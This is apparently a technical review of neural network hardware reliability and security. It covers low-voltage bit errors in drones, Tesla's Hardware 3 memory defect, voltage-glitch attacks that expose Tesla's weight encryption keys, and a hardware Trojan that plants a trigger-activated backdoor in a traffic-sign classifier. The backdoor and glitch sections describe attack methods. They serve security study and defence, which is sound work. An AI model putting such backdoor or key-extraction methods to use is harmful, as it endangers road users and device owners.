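The full gain is available only when designing a new drone, because lowering the voltage on a finished drone leaves the heatsink as heavy as before. The weights also come from a heatsink calculator, not from a built drone. The 27-gram drone mentioned earlier, whose processor averages 60 milliwatts, would probably need no heatsink, so it would have no heatsink weight to save.

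Much of the energy saving also requires no error tolerance. At 0.86 Vmin, the network's memory would contain 0.2 wrong bits on average, so most chips would have none. Flight energy was 11.2% lower at that voltage, and going down to 0.77 Vmin added only 4.4 percentage points to the saving. An ordinary network could probably have worked at some of the voltages in between too.

The paper also reports that, compared with operation at Vmin, its best result gives 10.95% less flight energy, 11.99% more missions and 2.04 times lower processing energy. The last figure does not fit the paper's other results. If energy falls with the square of the voltage, going from 1 volt to Vmin reduces it by a factor of 2.04, but going from Vmin to 0.77 Vmin reduces it by a factor of only about 1.7. The other two figures may contain the same mistake.

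Energy savings in other cases varied with the share of power used for computing. On the 80-gram Tello, where computing used 2.8% of the power, flight energy fell by 9.91%. A larger network raised the share to 4.1% and the saving to 13.12%. The best voltage was 0.76 Vmin in open surroundings and 0.80 Vmin in those crowded with obstacles, where a wrong move is more likely to end in a collision. The drones in MAVFI also lost the most missions in the most crowded environment.

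In MulBERRY, the drones share what they learn through a server and take turns running at normal and low voltage. In simulation, this lowered flight energy by 18.97% and allowed 22.07% more missions. Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *FortiSky*, added training against bit flips chosen by an attacker, because training with random flips gave little protection against them. They report 3.73 times lower processing energy and 14.6% lower flight energy for a group of four drones. Both follow-ups also rely on a lighter heatsink.

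### Robots that spend more energy on computing

Lower voltage has a more direct benefit in robots whose computers use a large share of the power. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) cite a four-legged robot whose computers used over half of its power. They simulated an accelerator running an agent in the video game Minecraft. A large language model breaks each task into steps, such as collecting wood, and a smaller network chooses the individual movements. Here the errors were in the arithmetic units, where signals arrive too late at low voltage.

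The language model failed at a much lower error rate than the smaller network. Its success rate collapsed at about 2 wrong bits in 100 million, whereas the smaller network still worked at nearly 1 in 10,000. One reason is that the language model runs rarely, so a single bad instruction can misdirect the agent for hundreds of steps. The smaller network chooses again at every step and can correct its last mistake. As with the drones, errors made tasks take longer and so use more energy.

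Xie and colleagues also found an effective range check for 8-bit accelerators. Their circuit checks the 24-bit sums before the hardware reduces them to 8 bits, and sets any that are too large to zero. Range checks on the 8-bit activations often detect nothing. When 1 in 100,000 bits in the language model was wrong, the circuit raised success on two tasks from 0% to 85% and 83%. It added only 0.08% to the chip's area.

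Together with other measures, the check allowed lower voltages, which cut computing energy by 40.6% on average. The team estimates that this would extend battery life by 15–30% in robots that use about as much energy for computing as for movement, or more. In a drone that uses 5% of its energy for computing, the same cut would save about 2% of its total energy.

### Putting sensitive layers on the more reliable accelerator

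Some devices contain two different accelerators and can split a network's layers between them. Software usually chooses the split to save time and energy. *AFarePart* (December 2025) adds a third goal, losing as little accuracy as possible when bits flip. It starts with 60 random splits, simulates each with and without faults, and combines and alters the best ones over 60 generations. Sensitive layers therefore tend to end up on the more reliable accelerator.

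The tests simulated three image classifiers on two research accelerators, Eyeriss and SIMBA. With faults in both weights and activations, AlexNet classified 69.2% of images correctly, compared with 41.5% when an existing tool divided the layers without considering faults. This gain of 27.7 percentage points is the largest in the paper, and the gain for ResNet-18 was 10.7 points. The paper reports average increases of 9.7% in time and 4.3% in energy, but the extra energy varied widely. SqueezeNet, the smallest of the three classifiers, needed 29–40% more energy.

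In the simulation, each of the four lowest bits in a 16-bit number had a 20% chance of flipping, about 800 times BERRY's error rate at 0.77 Vmin. But these flips can change a number by at most 15 steps out of 65,536. Rounding a 16-bit number to 8 bits changes it by up to 128 steps, and networks usually lose little accuracy from that. The large losses in the tests therefore suggest that much of the number format's range was unused, which would make the low bits more important than usual.

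AFarePart can also divide the layers again during operation if accuracy drops by more than 1%. A drone in flight has no correct answers to compare its outputs with, so it would need reference images to detect such a drop. Classification accuracy may also be the wrong goal for a drone. MAVFI's results suggest choosing the division with the fewest failed missions, which would require simulated flights for each candidate.

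### From the simulator to real flight

The low-voltage studies take their error rates and patterns from measurements on memory chips, but they model the processor's energy use, the heatsink and the flights. The FortiSky team says its simulator was validated in real flight, but its flights with bit errors were simulated.

Real drones behave somewhat differently from simulated ones even when their chips work properly. In *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control*, Ferede, de Croon and colleagues (2023) flew a quadcopter controlled directly by a neural network. The flights succeeded but differed from the simulation, largely because the model had left out some turning forces. Bit errors could do more harm on a real drone than in simulation, because the network already has to cope with unexpected responses from the drone. They could also do less harm if the drone's ordinary stabilising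 software corrected some of the bad commands.

*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes later flight tests of a 1.2-kilogram quadcopter, which flew a square pattern with a neural network running on its flight controller, the small processor that stabilises the drone. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, handled take-off and landing, and an external camera system tracked the drone's position. The flights tested normal operation, without deliberate faults.

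*Glitch in the Sky* (2026) describes tests on real hardware that disturb the supply voltage of an STM32 microcontroller, from the family of chips used in that quadcopter's flight controller. It also describes simulated faults in the PX4 software. The target is conventional flight software rather than a neural network.

Combining the two approaches would be a practical way to check the simulations. Researchers could use software to flip bits in the network's weights during a real flight, without a low-voltage chip, and let the standard autopilot take over if the drone went off course. This would show whether bit errors lengthen real flights as much as simulated ones, but testing the heatsink calculation would require building the lighter drone.

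## The memory defect in Tesla's Hardware 3 driving computer

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in Texas on 3 December 2026, a car owner asked Elon Musk about the slow memory of Hardware 3, which has two FSD chips. Musk answered that its effective memory bandwidth, the data a chip can actually fetch from memory each second, is about an eighth of that of its successor, AI4. Tesla had intended it to be a third. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), Musk blamed a third-party circuit in the chip's network controller and said it was like a hardware defect.

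The memory defect in Hardware 3 delivers correct numbers too slowly, whereas the faults in the drone and USB stick experiments produced wrong numbers. It is also far more widespread than any random fault. Electrek (2025) estimates that Tesla built about 4 million cars with Hardware 3 between April 2019 and late 2023, and WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports that the company's German factory kept installing the computer until spring 2024.

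The network in question has nothing to do with neural networks. It consists of the wires and switches that carry data between the parts of a chip, including the connection to external memory. Musk did not explain how the faulty circuit slows this traffic. One way it could happen is through a limit on how many requests can be under way at once:

bandwidth = data under way ÷ waiting time per request

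Suppose each request fetches 64 bytes and takes 100 nanoseconds. A chip then needs about 106 requests in progress at once to reach 68 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the figure Tesla published for Hardware 3. If the controller could handle only 44 at once, the bandwidth would drop to 28 GB/s, although every request would still return the correct data.

Musk also did not name the supplier or say when Tesla discovered the fault. The name matters to other companies because suppliers often sell the same circuit block to several chip designers. If the fault is in the block itself, other chips may have it too. Alternatively, the block may work as its supplier specified, and Tesla may have connected or configured it badly.

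### How much bandwidth is missing

Tesla announced the 68 GB/s per chip in 2019. The published figure for AI4 is 224 GB/s, which is 3.3 times as high and close to the intended factor of three. An eighth of 224 GB/s is 28 GB/s, or about 41% of what Tesla announced. WinFuture credits this calculation to the news site Electrek. Musk's two ratios alone give nearly the same result, since an eighth is 38% of a third.

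The 28 GB/s figure is an estimate and may be a little too high, because it assumes that AI4's memory reaches its published maximum bandwidth, which memory rarely does in practice. If AI4 achieved 80% of that maximum, an eighth would be 22 GB/s.

The effect on a neural network depends on how much data the chip has to fetch for each camera frame. The amounts in this table are illustrative, since Tesla's actual networks may need more or less:

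| Data fetched per frame | Time at 68 GB/s | Time at 28 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 32 MB | 0.5 ms | 1.1 ms |
| 100 MB | 1.5 ms | 3.6 ms |
| 500 MB | 7.4 ms | 17.9 ms |
| 1,000 MB | 14.7 ms | 35.7 ms |

The defect adds 2.1 milliseconds to a 100 MB transfer. A car at 108 km/h travels about 6 centimetres in that time, which hardly matters. A 1,000 MB transfer takes longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second, so the computer cannot keep up. If it then processed only every second frame, the car would travel 2 metres between processed frames instead of 1.

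The limit is tighter with several cameras. If the computer ran a 100 MB network separately on each frame from eight cameras, at 30 frames per second per camera, it would have 4.2 milliseconds per frame. Transferring the weights would take 3.6 milliseconds of that, compared with 1.5 at the published bandwidth. Engineers can reduce the traffic by loading each layer's weights once for all eight frames, but the chip then has to store the intermediate results for all eight at the same time.

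### Which networks the defect slows down

A chip can fetch the next weights while its arithmetic units are still working on the current ones. The time for a layer is therefore roughly the longer of two times:

time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes ÷ bytes per second)

The two accelerators on an FSD chip can together perform about 37 trillion multiply-adds a second. They stay fully busy only if they use each 8-bit weight about 540 times per fetch at a memory bandwidth of 68 GB/s, or about 1,300 times at 28 GB/s.

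Convolutional layers, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, reuse their weights a great deal. A layer that produces a grid of 100 by 100 positions uses each weight 10,000 times and is limited by arithmetic at either bandwidth. With a grid of 30 by 30, each weight is used 900 times. That would be enough at 68 GB/s, but at 28 GB/s the layer runs at only about two-thirds of full speed. A fully connected layer uses each weight just once per input, so it depends almost entirely on memory and takes 2.4 times as long with the defect. (These figures count only the weights. Intermediate results that do not fit on the chip add to the traffic.)

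Networks that fit in the chip's own memory (32 MB per accelerator) largely avoid the problem because their weights can stay there between frames. The defect may therefore have done little harm while Tesla's networks were small, and more as they grew.

Adding memory does not remove this limit. Ro (2026), in *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD*, reported that Tesla planned an updated AI4 chip with 32 GB of memory instead of 16. The extra memory could hold a larger network, but the chip would still have to fetch the additional weights through its memory connection.

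### A safety limit without a wrong answer

The checks that catch corrupted numbers do not detect this defect. ECC finds no flipped bits, checksums match, and a reference image produces the correct result. A watchdog timer would notice only if a result missed its deadline, and engineers normally design the software to prevent that. They can use a smaller network, process fewer frames, or allow more time for each result.

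Any of these choices can make the car less safe. If the software has 10 milliseconds per frame to fetch weights, the chip can fetch 680 MB at the published bandwidth but only 280 MB with the defect. A smaller network will often recognise less, particularly in rare situations. If it then misses a cyclist at dusk, the mistake looks like any other neural network error, and anyone who examines the computer will find every circuit working as built.

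This makes it hard to connect the defect with an accident. Neither WinFuture nor IT之家 reports a crash caused by it. A log showing that a result arrived too late for the car to react would be evidence of a direct link. To test for an indirect link, through a smaller network, Tesla could train one network to fit 68 GB/s and another to fit 28 GB/s, then run both on the same recorded drives and count what each one misses. The test would not need a repaired chip, because any computer can run the two networks slowly.

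A failure rate in FIT is not useful here either, because the defect is closer to a systematic failure than to a random one. Whether it endangers a safety function under ISO 26262 depends on the response time the designers specified. If the reduced software always meets its deadlines, the hardware is slow but arguably not unsafe as the standard defines it, even if the smaller network recognises less.

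Engineers could have found the shortfall on the first sample chips by running a simple program that copies large blocks of data and times the transfers. It would have been especially clear with all the chip's processors using the memory at once. Tesla may therefore have known about the problem early, but Musk's answer does not confirm whether it did.

Overheating is a different problem from slow memory. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) includes a picture captioned as showing Hardware 3 overheating under FSD v14 Lite, the reduced version of Tesla's driving software for these cars. The caption is not an official finding and gives no cause or number of cases. Slow memory would not obviously heat a chip, because arithmetic units use less power when idle. Software that keeps the chip busy for more of each second could heat it, and a processor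 that gets too hot usually slows down or switches off. Temperature logs from affected cars would help establish whether this happens and whether memory traffic contributes.

### Why the second chip does not help

Hardware 3 has two identical chips to guard against random faults, but both have the bandwidth defect on every drive. They fetch the same data at the same reduced speed and produce identical answers, so comparing the answers does not reveal the defect.

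Tesla could recover some of the speed by running half of the network on each of the computer's two chips. Together they would have about 56 GB/s of memory bandwidth, less than the 68 GB/s announced for one chip. The chips would also have to exchange intermediate results, and neither could run the whole network at full speed if the other failed, which would weaken the redundancy that protects against random faults.

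A backup chip of a different design could avoid the defect if it did not contain the same third-party block, but even chips from competing companies can share a supplier. Shin's tests also showed that two different processors can produce different outputs when running the same 8-bit network, even when both work correctly.

Because the FSD chip is an ASIC, only new hardware can remove the fault, though software can reduce how much data the chip has to fetch. The owner of an FPGA could perhaps load a corrected circuit instead. The defect takes effect without anyone interfering with the computer, whereas the voltage attacks on its start-up require interference.

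### Tesla's explanations and offers

When Tesla started selling these cars, Musk assured buyers that they had all the hardware needed for autonomous driving. By the third-quarter 2024 results call he was "not 100% sure", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk finally admits Tesla's HW3 might not support full self-driving*. In January 2025 he said the computer was not powerful enough. According to IT之家, Tesla's explanation up to the December meeting was that it had underestimated how much computing power autonomous driving needed.

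Musk had already pointed to memory in April 2026. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* reports that he called memory bandwidth the "chokepoint" and said Hardware 3 could not support unsupervised driving, in which nobody has to watch the road. Quartz (2026) records that he also gave the factor of eight on the April call. He presented it then as a difference between two generations of hardware, and in December he added that a fault accounted for part of it.

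The two explanations are compatible. Even without the defect, Hardware 3 would have only a third of AI4's bandwidth, and customers' cars with AI4 still need a driver's supervision. The older cars would also need new cameras, according to Quartz. Better software can make up for a lot of missing hardware, though. In 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), a record of the December meeting, Musk says the software on AI4 is about ten times as efficient as it was in early 2025. A similar gain on Hardware 3 would far outweigh the factor of 2.4 lost to the defect, but some of the methods that work on AI4 may depend on its faster memory. It is therefore unclear whether Hardware 3 would have been good enough without the defect.

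Tesla's offers have changed along with its explanations:

| Date | What Tesla offered or said |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Musk raises the possibility of a free hardware upgrade |
| April 2026 | A discounted trade-in, or a new computer and cameras fitted in small city factories |
| July 2026 | Owners should wait for a next-generation chip |
| October 2026 | No answer to a shareholder question about free upgrades |
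| December 2026 | Transfer of the FSD package to a new car, and a discount |

Billionaires.Africa (2026) noted in April that Musk gave no timetable for the small factories. Electrek (2026), which is strongly critical of Tesla, reported in July that the next-generation chip was not yet in volume production and that Tesla's humanoid robot would get it first. The October question ranked fifth among those shareholders had submitted, and Lambert notes that Tesla answered several lower-ranked ones. WinFuture describes the December offer as a free transfer plus a discount, while Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, describes it as one or the other. Musk gave neither an amount nor a starting date.

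Tesla did not announce replacement computers for these cars at the December meeting. WinFuture also relays a report that the company has dropped AI4.5 because of problems with memory bandwidth. This interim chip had seemed the most likely replacement.

The offer is for the estimated 300,000 of the 4 million owners who bought the FSD package, and they have to buy another Tesla to take it up. The other owners have the same chips, which also run Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. About 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined a Netherlands-based initiative that is preparing legal action. They want refunds for the FSD package, which cost up to $15,000 in the United States, and compensation for their cars' lost value. Musk's answer could help them, because courts may treat a hardware defect differently from a wrong estimate of the computing power the cars would need.

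Tesla has disputed before whether a hardware problem counts as a safety defect. In January 2021 the US road safety regulator asked the company to recall older Model S and Model X cars because flash memory in their central display computer wore out and made the unit fail. Tesla recalled the cars, but in its reply, *NHTSA Engineering Analysis 20-003*, it disagreed that this wear was a defect. In that case the regulator could point to units that had stopped working. With Hardware 3, it would have to show that the computer's answers, though still correct, come too late, or that the smaller network it has to run makes the car unsafe.

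## Voltage attacks on the start-up of Tesla's driving computers

Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin made Hardware 3 run software that Tesla had not approved by lowering the supply voltage for an instant during start-up. The attack requires having the board on a workbench. Similar attacks worked on the Nvidia chip in Tesla's earlier computers and on Hardware 3's successor, Hardware 4, also known as AI4. The attacks target the processors that start the computer, not the neural network accelerators, but they can expose the networks' weights.

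### How the computer checks its software

A driving computer keeps its software in flash memory, which anyone with the board can rewrite. The manufacturer therefore signs each piece of software. It computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes, and combines it with a private key to produce a signature. The chip checks the signature against the software using a matching public key, which cannot be used to create new signatures.

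*Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes the start-up sequence of Hardware 4. A small, unchangeable program in the chip reads Tesla's root certificate, which contains a public key, from flash memory and compares the certificate's hash with a value stored permanently in the chip. The root certificate verifies a second certificate, the second verifies a third, and the third verifies the first loader. This loader checks the next program, and so on until Linux starts.

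Every check relies on the ones before it. If the chip accepts a false root certificate, attackers can sign the remaining software with their own keys, and it will pass the later checks.

### What a voltage drop does

Low voltage makes signals arrive too late, so flip-flops store wrong values, as in Xie's simulated accelerator. An attacker lowers the voltage only briefly, at a chosen moment. In *SoK*, an introduction to fault injection, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which disturbing the clock caused the same faults as disturbing the voltage.

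If the wrong value affects an instruction, the processor may skip it. A simplified signature check has three steps:

1. Work out whether the signature is valid.
2. If it is invalid, jump to the error routine.
3. Run the software.

A processor that skips step 2 runs the software even though it has found the signature invalid. In Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*, Christian Werling, one of the Berlin researchers, described this effect in an earlier attack on Tesla's entertainment system: the processor "has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code".

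Most attempts fail, so the attacker's equipment restarts the chip and tries again. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, point out that a method with a 1% success rate and hundreds of attempts a second is better than one with a 10% success rate and only three attempts a second.

### The Nvidia chip in earlier Autopilot computers

The Autopilot computers that Tesla introduced in 2016 and 2017 used Nvidia's Tegra X2 chip. Nvidia had included a loader for factory tests that runs any code it receives without checking a signature. Nvidia disables this loader in chips sold to customers by setting fuses, tiny elements that can be set only once. Bittner's team found that a voltage drop could make the start-up processor run the loader despite the fuses.

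An automated search took about eight hours to produce the first two successes. After that, the attack usually worked in less than two seconds. The team copied the chip's protected start-up code and the keys that decrypt the next stage of software.

The earlier attack was on an Nvidia development board, not a Tesla computer. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (Katze, 2025) later demonstrated a related attack on Tesla's own hardware. Katze had set out to revive Magic Leap headsets, which use the same chip, the Tegra X2, and had become nearly useless when their maker shut down the activation servers. As in the earlier attack, fault injection on a development board revealed the start-up code, but Katze also found a programming error in the code's USB recovery mode. Every Tegra X2 has the error, and Nvidia cannot patch it.

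Katze's final attack works through USB and needs no voltage drop. A difficult hardware attack on a single board can therefore lead to an easier one on every chip of the same type.

### From Hardware 3 to Hardware 4

Tesla replaced the Nvidia chip with its own design in 2019. On 27 December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob presented an attack on this design at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. They used a board from a scrapped car and tools worth about 600 euros, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) reports that adjusting the voltage drop took them several months.

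The attack made the computer load a recovery version of Linux that allows remote login. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) reports that the researchers gained full administrator rights and extracted program code, user data and a key that identifies that computer to Tesla's servers. They also recovered a deleted video of the driver and found a hidden mode that, they say, lets the car drive without the driver's intervention. Some of the data remained encrypted.

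Keysight calls the method basic and the lack of protection surprising. It has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells equipment for this kind of testing, but the low cost of the tools supports its point. Liu and colleagues estimate that equipment for voltage or clock attacks costs $50–600, compared with $4,000 to over $10,000 for electromagnetic pulse attacks.

Hardware 4 has a faster chip and an additional processor, but the researchers found no new protection against the attack. They had to remove more components from the board than with Hardware 3, and otherwise the method was mostly the same. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or one in about 206. At 33 attempts a second, this is one success every six seconds on average, and the whole series took half an hour. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts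 is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This gives about 80% after ten seconds and 99% after thirty, if the attempts are independent.

The 0.49% success rate is similar to those of three earlier voltage attacks listed in *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021), which succeeded in 0.41–0.63% of attempts. But those experiments each took 17–21 hours to make 12,705 to 22,118 attempts, so a success came only about every 9 to 16 minutes. Hardware 4 is easier to attack mainly because attempts can be repeated about 100 times as fast.

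These figures exclude the work of preparing the board, and other Hardware 4 chips may respond differently. The team's peer-reviewed paper on fault attacks against an electric car, *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, 2025), appeared almost two years after the Hardware 3 talk.

### The key to the weights

Tesla encrypts the weights of its networks. The computer downloads the encrypted weights and receives the weight encryption key from Tesla's servers in a separate, signed message. The chip's safety processor decrypts this key. The weights exist unencrypted only in the accelerator's protected memory.

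The decrypted key passes through the safety processor's ordinary memory. An attacker who controls the start-up can replace the software on this processor and read the key from that memory. With the key and a copy of the encrypted file, the attacker can decrypt the weights on any computer without reading the accelerator's protected memory.

Kühnapfel and colleagues list which keys an attacker can obtain:

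| Key | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | exposed |
| Weight encryption key | decrypts the networks' weights | exposed |
| Storage key | encrypts the stored data | possibly exposed |
| Chip's root key | permanent secret of the chip | apparently safe |
| Chip's AES and HMAC keys | protect other keys and data | apparently safe |

The chip's encryption circuit holds keys in slots. Software can use the circuit to decrypt data with the key in a slot, but cannot read the key itself. This can protect a key even after an attacker has taken over the processor. The attacker can still misuse the key while in control of the chip, but cannot copy it and use it elsewhere.

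Kühnapfel and colleagues do not report decrypting and rebuilding a complete driving network, nor do they say whether all cars receive the same weight encryption key. Whether the key is shared may matter little, because cars with the same computer and software version presumably run the same networks. Decrypting the weights from one of these cars would then reveal them for all the others.

### How weights help in designing deceptive signs

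Competitors could copy a stolen network, and attackers could use it to design images that it misclassifies. Suppose a network's score for "stop sign" were a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Making each pixel one step brighter or darker at random would typically change the score by only about 1, because most of the changes cancel out. Someone who knows the weights can lower the score by 100 by darkening every pixel with a positive weight by one step and brightening every pixel with a negative weight by one step.

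A real network is more complicated than one sum, but it behaves much like one when the changes are small. Attackers who have the weights can calculate how strongly each pixel affects the score, change the image slightly in the most harmful direction, and repeat. To design a sticker for a real sign, they would do this for many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions at once. Without the weights, they have to estimate the effects by testing many images, or train a similar network and hope the same sticker works on both.

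The attackers would also need to know the network's structure and how the computer prepares the camera images, which they could learn from the program code that the attacks expose. Even then, a sticker on a sign that deceives the network in one frame may not change how the car drives, because the car's several cameras capture the sign in many frames. Kühnapfel and colleagues mention deceptive inputs as a weakness that outside researchers could look for, but do not present a working example.

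### What an attacker still needs

All the voltage attacks require the attacker to take the computer out of the car, open it, remove components and connect equipment. The Berlin researchers therefore told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that drivers need not worry, Aussiedlerbote reports. To affect a car on the road, someone would have to reinstall the computer together with the attack equipment.

The attack does not permanently disable the signature check, so the equipment would have to stay in the car. At each start, the chip checks its software again and rejects the altered version unless another voltage drop makes it skip the check. Bittner and colleagues warn that a small hidden circuit could cause this drop every time. Hobbyists have built such circuits for the Nintendo Switch games console. Altered software could change how the car responds to obstacles or display a false speed, but none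 of the three research groups has demonstrated control of a moving car. Someone who can secretly remove the driving computer could also tamper with the brakes.

Information theft is a more realistic danger. An attacker can buy a computer from a scrapped car and work on it for months without going near the eventual target. The board key identifies only one computer, and Tesla could presumably block it, but stolen weights remain useful as long as other cars run the same network, and probably longer if the next version is similar.

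### Crash investigation and privacy

The Berlin researchers argue that outsiders have good reasons to open these computers. The protections that keep Tesla's code from competitors also keep camera recordings and sensor data from independent crash investigators. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data show that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but the data are redacted. Direct access to the computer might let an investigator check such data without relying on Tesla.

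Recovering the deleted video from the Hardware 3 board supports the argument for privacy research, since an owner could not otherwise have known that it still existed. But anyone who buys a scrapped computer could recover the previous owner's recordings in the same way. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin researchers hack Tesla's autopilot* reports that the team also reconstructed GPS data.

Voltage attacks are a poor long-term method for investigators. They require changes to the board, which a manufacturer could challenge in court, and they may not reveal the encrypted data. Kühnapfel and colleagues expect outside analysis to become harder. Tesla's earlier computers did not encrypt their stored data, but the newer ones do. A legal duty to give investigators complete data would be more reliable and would not depend on a security flaw, though investigators would still need a way to check that the data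 were complete.

### Responses from Nvidia and Tesla

Nvidia repeated the 2021 experiments and confirmed that fault injection affects the Tegra X2 and earlier chips. It told Bittner's team that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. The team had seen leaked start-up code for an updated version of the Tegra X1, the X2's predecessor. That code already contained most of the software protections the team recommends, none of which were in the X2.

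The researchers informed Tesla about the Hardware 3 attack before their talk, but the company did not answer questions from *Der Spiegel*. *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* notes that Tesla had not responded publicly. Hardware 4 was already in production in 2023, so its lack of new protection does not prove that Tesla ignored the warning. But the Tegra X2 paper had appeared two years earlier and said that Tesla's cars used the chip.

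### Making the attack harder

Software updates cannot easily fix the problem, because the first check is part of the chip's permanent code. For existing chips, Nvidia suggested covering the board with tough resin and metal shields, and building voltage-smoothing components into the board, where they are hard to remove. These measures would slow an attacker, but Bittner and colleagues note that someone who needs to break only one chip could move it to a specially made board.

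New chips can include circuits that monitor the voltage and stop the processor when the voltage drops. Nvidia has patented a version in which parts of the chip with separate power supplies monitor each other. Some voltage drops may still escape detection. Voltage regulators inside the chip would make the supply harder for an attacker to reach, but they would not stop electromagnetic pulses like those used on Intel's stick.

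The start-up code can also repeat important checks, so that skipping one instruction is not enough to bypass them. If an attacker had to defeat two checks separately, each with the chance measured on Hardware 4, about one attempt in 42,000 would succeed. At 33 attempts a second, the attack would still take 21 minutes on average. Three checks would raise the average to three days. A one-second pause after each failed start would raise the averages to almost 12 hours with two checks and about 100 days with three.

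These estimates assume that the checks fail independently, which may be too optimistic. A longer voltage drop might disturb two checks in a row, and two processors that share a power supply might produce the same error at the same time. Bittner and colleagues therefore recommend combining hardware and software measures, since neither can rule out a successful attack.

Designers can also limit the damage from a successful attack. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend keeping keys in key slots wherever possible. If the chip could decrypt the weight encryption key directly into a slot, an attacker who controlled the safety processor could no longer copy it. Tesla might be able to make this change in an update if the existing encryption circuit supports it, but anyone who had already copied a key could still decrypt the weights protected by that key.

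## A hidden circuit that makes an FPGA misread traffic signs

The signature checks in Tesla's computers protect only the software. A chip with a malicious circuit can run approved software and an approved network and still give an answer that an attacker chose.

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) built a hidden circuit, called a hardware Trojan, into a commercial FPGA accelerator. The Trojan replaces 30 of a network's weights as they enter the chip. The network still reads ordinary traffic signs about as well as before, but it usually mistakes a stop sign for a right-of-way sign if the image contains a certain pattern. Researchers call this hidden behavior a backdoor and the pattern its trigger. The stored copy of the network never changes, so software that checks this copy doesn't detect the attack.

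### Four stages

Chip designers usually don't know which networks their accelerator will run, and the network may not exist yet when they finish. The attack therefore happens in stages:

1. Someone adds the Trojan to the accelerator's design. It contains no replacement weights yet and does nothing.
2. Once the device is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of its network and works out which weights to change.
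3. The attacker loads the replacement weights into the Trojan, for example in a workshop or through a software update.
4. Whenever the chip runs the network, the Trojan swaps the weights.

Different people can carry out these stages without knowing the details of the others' work. An attacker could also put the Trojan into every car of one model and load the harmful weights into only a few.

### A backdoor made of a few weights

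The Trojan has to store the replacement weights in the chip, so the attacker wants as few as possible. Warnecke's team changed only the last layer, which computes one score for each kind of sign. They designed the trigger to produce a very high value in one of this layer's input activations.

Suppose this activation is normally about 2 but rises to 100 when the trigger is in the image. Increasing its weight for "right of way" by 3 then adds about 6 to that score for an ordinary image and 300 for an image with the trigger. Adding 6 rarely changes the answer, but adding 300 usually makes it "right of way".

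The team used 30 photographs of stop signs they had taken in their own city and didn't need the network's training data.

A larger trigger needs fewer changed weights, because it can raise the activation further. The table gives the number of changes needed for the backdoor to work on 90% of images, before conversion to 8-bit numbers:

| Trigger's share of the image | Earlier method | Fewest changes | Smaller changes |
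|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,339 | 139 | 617 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 13 | 80 |
| 4% | 87 | 3 | 63 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 2 | 7 |

The method that changes the fewest weights fails when the network uses 8-bit numbers, because the largest weight sets the size of one step in the 8-bit format. If the weights range from −1.27 to 1.27, a step is 0.01, and the chip stores a weight of 0.5 as 50. If the backdoor raises one weight to 2.54, a step becomes 0.02, and the chip stores the same 0.5 as 25. In the experiment, two large changes altered all 43,739 last-layer weights that the team counted, far too many for a small hidden circuit. The team therefore used a method that also penalises large changes.

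The number of changes also depends on the network. With a trigger covering 2.25% of the image, the network the team put on the chip needed 80 changes, while three networks with larger last layers needed 499 to 654. A face recognition network with over 10 million weights in its last layer needed five changes with a trigger covering 7% of the image.

### Inside the accelerator

The team ran the VGG-16 network on Xilinx's DPU, an accelerator that customers can load onto the company's FPGAs. They used a ZCU104 board, which has a Zynq UltraScale+ chip. VGG-16 is a deeper version of VGG-11, which Kučerák and colleagues tested on Intel's stick.

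The weights arrive from external memory in blocks. The Trojan compares the address of each block with a stored list, and if it finds a match, it passes the replacement weights to the arithmetic units, which process them normally.

This defeats most of the protections against accidental faults. A checksum or signature for the stored network still matches. ECC in the on-chip memory would calculate its check bits from the replacement weights and find no error. A second chip of the same design would make the same replacement, so their outputs would match.

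Warnecke and colleagues describe the Trojan as inactive unless the target network is running, but the version they built identifies the network only by its memory addresses. A different network at the same addresses would presumably also receive the wrong weights, and might work noticeably worse. A software update that moved the weights would disable the attack until someone loaded a new list of addresses. An update that only adjusted the weights might leave the attack working, since the backdoor kept a high success rate after the team trained the network further on new images.

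### How well it worked

The team used a public collection of German traffic sign images. The original network classified 97.43% of the test images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 94.49% after conversion to 8 bits. Accuracy stayed at about 94% with the backdoor, so measuring accuracy on ordinary signs would not reveal the attack.

The seven changes that had been enough before the conversion worked less well on the chip. With 30 changes, the backdoor succeeded on 78.15% of images with the trigger. The rate levelled off at 83% after about 40 changes.

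The paper reports that the 30 weights make up 0.069% of the network's parameters, but this is their share of the last layer. VGG-16 has over 14 million weights in its convolutional layers alone, so their share of the whole network is about two in a million or less.

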